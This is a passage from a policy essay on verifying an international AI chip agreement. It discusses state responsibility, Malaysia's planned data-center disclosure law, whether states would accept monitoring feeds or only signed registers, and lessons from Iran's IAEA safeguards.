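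The International Court of Justice applied the distinction after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. It held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, but did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran. The occupation became an act of the state when Iran's leaders endorsed it and kept the hostages. Similarly, an operator that secretly disabled sensors to hide 1,400 chips would not have acted for its government. If the government learned of the hidden chips and signed a declaration of 20,000 anyway, the false declaration would be an act of the government.

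A government could still be at fault for not looking, even if it knew nothing. "Due diligence" is the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by others. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained what this requires of states that sponsor private companies to explore for minerals on the ocean floor. A sponsor has to pass suitable laws and enforce them, and if it does, it is not liable for damage that a company causes by breaking them. In a chip agreement, the equivalent would be to license operators, inspect them, punish false entries and keep the records.

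Due diligence requires a government to make an effort, while a duty to file a correct and complete register requires it to achieve a result. A careful government deceived by a smuggler could therefore still have filed an incorrect register. The agreement should make this explicit and let the government's diligence determine how severely the other parties respond.

| Party | Answers for | Answers to |
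|---|---|---|
| Operator | Accurate entries and undisturbed sensors | The national authority, under national law |
| Chip maker | Correct keys, software and sales records | The verification body by contract, and its own government |
| National authority | Checking operators' figures and replying on time | Its own government |
| State | The register, its officials' conduct and due diligence over companies | The other parties |
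| Verification body | Sound software, correct readings and confidentiality | All the parties |

The chip maker is the hardest party to hold responsible. If a faulty update by an American company made 1,400 chips disappear from a feed in Brazil, the United States would not ordinarily be responsible, and Brazil could not easily sue the company under the treaty. The treaty should at least require the maker's home state to investigate. It should also require the verification body to pay for any inspection caused by its faulty software, because an international organization is usually immune from suits in national courts.

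### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia is trying to assign some of these duties now, under pressure from US export controls. On November 12, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the law would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know who the operators and their large cloud customers are, and where they are located. Of 117 approved projects, 55 were operating. Johari said that if American authorities needed confirmation, "they can always check with the government for us to confirm" (The Vanguard USA, 2026, citing the state news agency Bernama).

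Under a chip agreement, operators would report figures and a minister would vouch for them, but the ministry could not yet have vouched for much. As of November 24, operators had not given it details about their customers in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). On December 1, Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Parliament is not due to receive the data center bill until 2027.

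The government also gave several answers about one company. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the United States suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On November 12 Johari said there were no plans to investigate it. A day later his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether the firm had re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). By November 15 the home minister had disclosed that police had been investigating the wider allegations of chip diversion since April 2025, according to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Another government asking Malaysia to confirm the facts that week would have received a different answer from each office. A treaty would avoid this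 by naming one authority whose statement counts.

Johari was cautious about accusations too. On November 18 he said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and wanted to see shipping manifests first. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. In effect, he was applying the rule that a declaration stands until someone disproves it. Twelve days later, Gigabyte said the servers found in Shanghai were a 72-chip rack it had delivered to the Malaysian buyer in late 2025 as a sample unit, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The contradicting evidence came from a manufacturer's serial numbers, not from anything a Malaysian operator had reported.

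Electricity data would not have revealed the rack. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls it "virtually impossible" to count accelerators accurately from power use alone. It notes that an H100 draws up to 700 watts and a newer B200 up to 1,000, that neither always runs at its limit, and that servers and cooling also need power. Suppose a building draws 20 megawatts at full load. Including its share of the server, each H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts and each B200 about 1.8. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, so the building could hold anywhere from 7,400 B200s to 12,800 H100s. The 7,400 B200s would have more computing capacity, since each has more than twice that of an H100. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, less than 1 percent of the building's load.

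Power data are better at showing changes, but the law's definitions would make those changes harder to interpret too. Data centers will have to declare only GPUs that fall under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post. Other accelerators in the same building would use electricity without being declared, so an honest operator could seem to be hiding chips.

The law also has to decide who the operator is. According to a New York Times investigation summarized in *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, Speedmatrix ran Nvidia hardware for the Chinese company Alibaba in a building owned by the Malaysian firm YTL. YTL denies the allegations and says it provides space, power, cooling and connections, not computing services. A landlord in that position can report its electricity bill accurately but knows about the chips only from its tenant. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB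 Research, told a Malaysian newspaper that such landlords may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing capacity (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). The tenant that owns or runs the chips should therefore have to list their serial numbers, and the landlord should confirm how many racks it hosts.

Tenants also move. DayOne, another landlord, is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 megawatts from it, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. If accelerators filled that space, 10,000 or more could leave within 90 days. DayOne's report would correctly show a fall, but Malaysia would need a report from the next landlord, or an export permit, to learn where they went. The ministry has required permits for exports of high-performance American AI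 chips since July 2025, yet The Rakyat Post reported that the government admits it lacks specific laws to stop the physical re-export of chips.

A list from Washington would give Malaysian officials names to investigate. But if they copied it into their own registry and confirmed the entries when asked, the two governments' records would agree even where the list was wrong. To check the entries, Malaysia would have to send someone into the buildings to read the serial numbers.

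## Who controls the feed, and what happens when it stops

An agreement can resolve a discrepancy between the feed and the register only while the feed is running. A government might never allow a feed in its data centers, or it might switch one off years later in a crisis. It could still be willing to sign a register every 90 days, because a register usually reveals far less than a feed.

### Why a state might sign a register and refuse a feed

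If a register lists 20,000 H100s at one site, a rival can use the speed the draft treaty assumes to work out that the site could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP before the next register. A feed that also reported how busy the chips were would show the rival how much of that capacity the operator had used, and when. Chips that ran near full power for 60 days and then fell idle would suggest that a company had just finished a training run of about 10^26 FLOP, perhaps months before it announced the model. Officials can also read every line of a register before they submit it, but a feed sends data without their approval.

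The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Each government needs to see enough of the other's arsenal to judge whether it is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a war. If no amount of monitoring is both enough for one side and safe for the other, the two will keep arming even though a limit would save them both money. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

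Iraq's fears were justified. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the United Nations' cameras in Iraq, and had used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling the UN inspectors.

The 2026 War on the Rocks article on a US-Chinese agreement applies this argument to data centers. It uses Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which are easy to see and serve one purpose, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large data center falls between the two. Its power lines and cooling plant are visible, but the same chips may serve a chatbot company, a university and an intelligence service, so monitoring them for prohibited training could expose all three.

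The article also allows that a government might not want monitoring at all. If a lead in AI turned out to be permanent, warning the other side would weaken the leader's advantage, so the leader would have little reason to accept a feed of any design.

A signed register also reveals locations, since it contains addresses. This hardly matters for the largest data centers, which satellites can already see. But a government that expected air strikes might be as reluctant to list a building with 400 chips as to connect it to the feed.

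### Sending totals instead of details

The usual reply is to send less data. An on-site computer could collect the detailed readings and send only the building's total, or only whether that total agrees with the register to within 5 percent.

Over 90 days, hourly power readings from 20,000 chips would add up to 43 million numbers. A daily count between 0 and 20,000 carries at most 14.3 bits of information, or almost 1,300 bits over the period, and a daily yes or no carries at most 90 bits. If the answer was no, the computer could release only the serial numbers of the silent chips, which inspectors would need.

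Even a few bits can be valuable. A "no" on the day of a regional power failure would show a rival that the data center had no adequate backup. The War on the Rocks article warns that a series of totals may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images, power use, hiring and publications. The tools that help detect a prohibited run therefore also help extract secrets from the same data.

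The article itself proposes "filterability", meaning that both the monitoring technology and the institutions that run it should keep the evidence of compliance separable from everything else. The monitored state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, so that it does not have to rely on an inspector's promise to ignore the rest.

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing a device to check plutonium from dismantled warheads without revealing the warheads' design. It measured a sealed container and showed a green or red light for each question, such as whether the container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The host had to trust that the device leaked nothing, and the inspectors had to trust that nobody had rigged it to show green. Engineers built prototypes, but the project ended in 2002 and no inspector ever used the device on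 a real stockpile.

Jointly run equipment is meant to overcome that distrust. Two governments could agree on a design and build 20 identical units. Each could then take a few at random to dismantle at home, and the rest would go into data centers under both sides' seals. A state that hid a transmitter in a unit, or rigged it to falsely report compliance, would risk the other side choosing that unit to dismantle.

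Nobody has shown that this would work for AI chips against a determined government, and the War on the Rocks article calls it conjecture. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about purpose-built monitoring hardware, but their forecast of a few years assumes a serious effort by governments. Under the draft treaty, the Coalition Technical Body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This reassures those two countries because neither has to trust the body's staff, but a third country would be giving its data to both of the world's leading AI powers.

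### Whose equipment it is

A feed is also only as neutral as the organization that runs it. Nvidia, an American company, owns Fleet Intelligence, which will serve American export audits. Nvidia is also creating a post of vice president for global intelligence and national security. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, the vice president's team will work with intelligence agencies to assess risks involving Nvidia's products, services and customers.

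Nvidia has good reasons to help enforce its own country's laws, and smuggling is a real problem. But if a treaty relied on the same service, the United States would be one of the inspected parties, and a company subject to its laws would handle everyone's evidence. Washington could order Nvidia to hand over data or to stop serving a country. An order to stop would end that country's feed even though its government had done nothing wrong. Americans would object just as strongly to a feed run by Huawei.

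China raised this objection in 2025, before Fleet Intelligence existed. It concerned the H20, a weaker accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April and relented in July. In between, American legislators proposed a law that would require exported AI chips to verify their location. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20 and to supply documents. It cited the legislators' proposal and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

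Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either. He argued that such functions would help hackers, and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Bloomberg reported that within weeks Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20. They may also have wanted to help Chinese chip makers.

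The regulator published no evidence of a tracking function, and Nvidia could not prove that there was none. Software that an operator installs, such as Fleet Intelligence, differs from a hidden function in the hardware. The dispute still matters for a treaty, because a chip that reports its location to a foreign server is what the regulator was worried about. The draft's possible monitoring methods also include mechanisms that could switch a chip off remotely. If the Chinese government agreed to such a feed, it would have to defend at home a function it had treated as a threat when the supplier was American.

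### Iran's cameras, 2016 to 2022

Iran has been subject to both signed reporting and continuous monitoring. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, it limited its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. From January 2016, the IAEA could monitor much more than it could under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, in force since 1974. It had cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. At the Natanz plant, instruments on the pipes measured the level of enrichment continuously, so inspectors no longer had to wait for a laboratory to analyze samples.

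The United States left the deal in 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal on February 23, 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Two days earlier, IAEA head Rafael Grossi had negotiated a stopgap in Tehran under which the cameras would keep recording for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings. Iran would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions and erase them otherwise.

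The two sides extended the arrangement by a month, and then it lapsed, although most of the cameras kept running. In September 2021 Iran let inspectors service the equipment and replace the memory cards, which stayed in Iran under both sides' seals. The record from a centrifuge workshop in Karaj already had a gap by then. An attack there that June had destroyed one of the agency's four cameras and damaged another. Iran removed all four, and when it showed them to inspectors, the destroyed camera's storage unit was missing.

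In June 2022 the IAEA's governing board criticized Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. About 40 cameras that the agency operated under the ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in place. Iran let inspectors reinstall a few of the removed cameras in 2023, but kept the recordings.

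The IAEA calls the result a loss of "continuity of knowledge", meaning that inspectors who lose oversight of material for long enough lose track of it (Al-Monitor, 2026). The agency concluded that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made. Even if Iran had handed over every recording, there would have been no footage from the period after the cameras were removed.

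Storing recordings in the monitored country preserves evidence without immediately revealing sensitive information to foreign governments, but it also allowed Iran to withhold the recordings. A chip agreement could improve on this arrangement with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone edits the file. If the data center sent the verification body a fingerprint of each day's readings, the state could keep the readings but could not alter them unnoticed, although it could still withhold or destroy them.

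### What Iran still owed

When Iran withdrew from its commitments under the 2015 deal, it no longer accepted any duty to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) film its workshops. Its signed accounting was based on the 1974 agreement, which remained in force, so Iran kept reporting its uranium and inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants. The IAEA could therefore still estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on June 13, 2025. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. By the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope per bomb, the 440.9 kilograms would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. The IAEA could give no figure for centrifuges, which Iran was making in workshops the agency had not entered since February 2021.

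Signed reports and inspectors' regular access to the plants both contributed to the difference, but Iran kept letting the inspectors in because it still accepted the agreement behind the reports.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, and the United States joined in on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency. After that, the IAEA mainly asked Iran for documents:

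| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The agency reminds Iran that it aims to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within a month, so its check is already overdue. It has also asked for a special report on the uranium. |
| September 9, 2025 | In Cairo, Iran agrees to report on the bombed sites as soon as possible. |
| November 20, 2025 | The agency's board demands more information, and Iran declares the Cairo agreement terminated. |
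| January 29, 2026 | The agency warns that without reports and access it will not be able to conclude that no material was diverted. |
| February 2, 2026 | Iran replies that normal safeguards are "legally untenable and materially impracticable". |
| February 28, 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and inspections stop. |
| June 17, 2026 | Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian sign a memorandum that includes diluting the uranium under IAEA supervision. Trump declares it over on July 8. |
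| September 2026 | The board refers Iran to the UN Security Council. |
| November 13, 2026 | Grossi reports that the agency still cannot conclude that no declared material was diverted. |

The June memorandum appears in a Persian text of the November report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, Iran had not been referred in 20 years for failing to meet its reporting obligations.

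A year after the first attacks, Iran still owed the IAEA accounting reports, design information for its plants, and access to check both, according to the agency's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). For the bombed sites, it also owed the special report that safeguards agreements require without delay after a possible loss of material. The agency holds that a state cannot suspend these duties under any circumstances. According to its February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), Iran made its cooperation depend on an end to the threats against it, and Grossi answered that it could not do so.

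By late February 2026, Iran had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but it had given them no reports on the bombed facilities and no access to those sites. After the second round of attacks, inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power plant.

Iran's envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued in November that blaming Iran for the monitoring gap reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. China and Russia joined Iran in stating that full verification could resume only after attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible assurances against new ones, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* from Al-Manar, the television station of Lebanon's Hezbollah.

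The argument has some force. Nobody could expect inspectors to enter bombed tunnels during an air war. Reporting how much uranium survived would be much easier, but including its location would give Iran's enemies a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman's problem therefore also applies to signed declarations when the other side is willing to bomb what it finds. Iran also complains that inspections have served its enemies. When the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran suggested that this might tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi replied that the agency would try to protect confidential information.

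Declarations and satellite images each left large gaps. On June 12, 2025, the day before the first attack, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on the 13th but never got there, so they know the plant exists but not exactly where it is or whether it contains uranium. Commercial satellite images later showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying, and it had no current Iranian account to compare them with.

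The surviving duty therefore produced very little information, but it gave the IAEA a legal basis for asking, a deadline that Iran had missed, and a last declared quantity to ask about. The Business Times article reports that inspectors cannot locate 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The figure can be that precise because Iran's accounts were in order when the inspections stopped. If the IAEA had replaced those accounts with cameras alone, it would have known as little about the uranium as it did about the centrifuges.

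### Rules for silence

A feed can stop because of a war, a sanctions order, a broken cable or a decision to cheat. The agreement has to specify what follows before anyone knows the cause. Existing rules differ a great deal:

| Arrangement | What goes missing | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US Acid Rain Program | Readings from a smokestack | The plant reports substitute figures, which rise as the gaps grow |
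| Nuclear safeguards | Reports or access | The agency cannot give assurance, and its board decides what to do |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Information about a data center's customers | The exporter may need a license |
| Draft AI treaty | Enough assurance about how a site uses its chips | The chips must be shut down |

The chip rule, which the US Commerce Department put into effect on November 19, deals with the kind of data center that a compute register would cover. It closes a gap in the export controls that let a Chinese company rent an advanced accelerator in another country even if it could not buy one. An exporter now needs a license to send such chips to a data center anywhere if it has "knowledge" that the center provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. This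 measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

Exporters could try to avoid "knowledge" by not asking who the customers are. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the American law firm Holland & Knight, the rule therefore requires them to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough, the government presumes that the exporter has the knowledge, and the license requirement applies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the same provision more mildly, as a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve before proceeding. On that reading, an exporter might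 resolve it with evidence from other sources. The department is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may change the wording.

The duties also continue after delivery. A data center that already has the chips needs permission to start renting them to a restricted company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from another law firm, notes that this binds operators outside the United States. The requirement also departs from the department's earlier advice that selling computing capacity did not count as an export. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a license.

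The presumption is likely to get answers because a data center that tells its supplier nothing may not get its next shipment. A data center in Malaysia can ignore a letter from Washington, but American courts can punish its supplier, which therefore has a strong reason to press for an answer. Nobody has to prove that the data center did anything wrong, since the presumption leads only to a license application, which officials can still approve.

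Nuclear safeguards have no comparable default. The agreements do not use the term "non-compliance", and *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that member states have never agreed on a definition, so the board decides each case by vote. The board itself took no military or economic decision about Iran, but attacks on Iran followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months, as the Business Times article notes. This sequence does not show that the findings caused the attacks, but a government that expects a statement of uncertainty to be used to justify war has a strong reason to keep inspectors out or to bargain over what they may report.

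A chip agreement could borrow the American approach for its mildest penalty. Under the draft treaty, every transfer of chips already needs approval, so the verification body could withhold approval from a country whose feeds had stopped for more than, say, a week. The country would get no new chips until it restored the feeds or accounted for the chips it already had. This would work well against a country like Malaysia, which imports its accelerators, and much less well against China, which makes some of its own. It would hardly affect the United States, since so many of the world's chip designers are American.

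The draft's own rule, which shuts down the chips at any site that nobody can monitor, is much harsher. It makes sense for a treaty written out of fear of human extinction, and it removes the incentive to cut off a feed. But once the feed is off, the other parties need another way to check that the chips are off, such as inspectors in the building or a drop in its power use. A government that had just expelled inspectors would be unlikely to let them back in.

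### A declaration for when the feed is off

Whatever the penalty, the agreement should state what a government must still do when its data stop, and that duty should not depend on the feed. In Iran, the cameras depended on a political bargain over sanctions, and Iran used them as leverage when the bargain failed. If separate treaty articles required the feed and the register, a state that suspended the feed could not claim that the register requirement had lapsed too.

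The duty could also grow when the feed stops. Within 72 hours, for example, the state could owe a signed count for each site that stopped reporting, an explanation and a date for restoring the connection. It could then owe a new count every two weeks instead of every 90 days. If a foreign company or government had cut the connection, the state would still owe the counts but would face no penalty for the interruption.

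A government under threat of attack could sign a declaration without publishing its sites' addresses. It would keep the full register and give the verification body only a signed fingerprint of each site's entry. Each entry would need to include a long random number, because otherwise a rival could test likely addresses until one produced the same fingerprint. Once the danger had passed, the state would reveal the entries one by one, and inspectors could check that officials had not rewritten them. Until then nobody could tell whether the entries were true, so the method would suit a short war better than a standoff like the one over Iran.

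Restarting verification would be easier than it has been with uranium, because accelerators have serial numbers. A sample of 149 chips per site has a 95 percent chance of exposing a 2 percent gap, so inspectors could check a country with 50 sites by reading 7,450 serial numbers. They could do this in weeks if the last signed register before the interruption was accurate. Without a signed register, they would have no list to draw the sample from.
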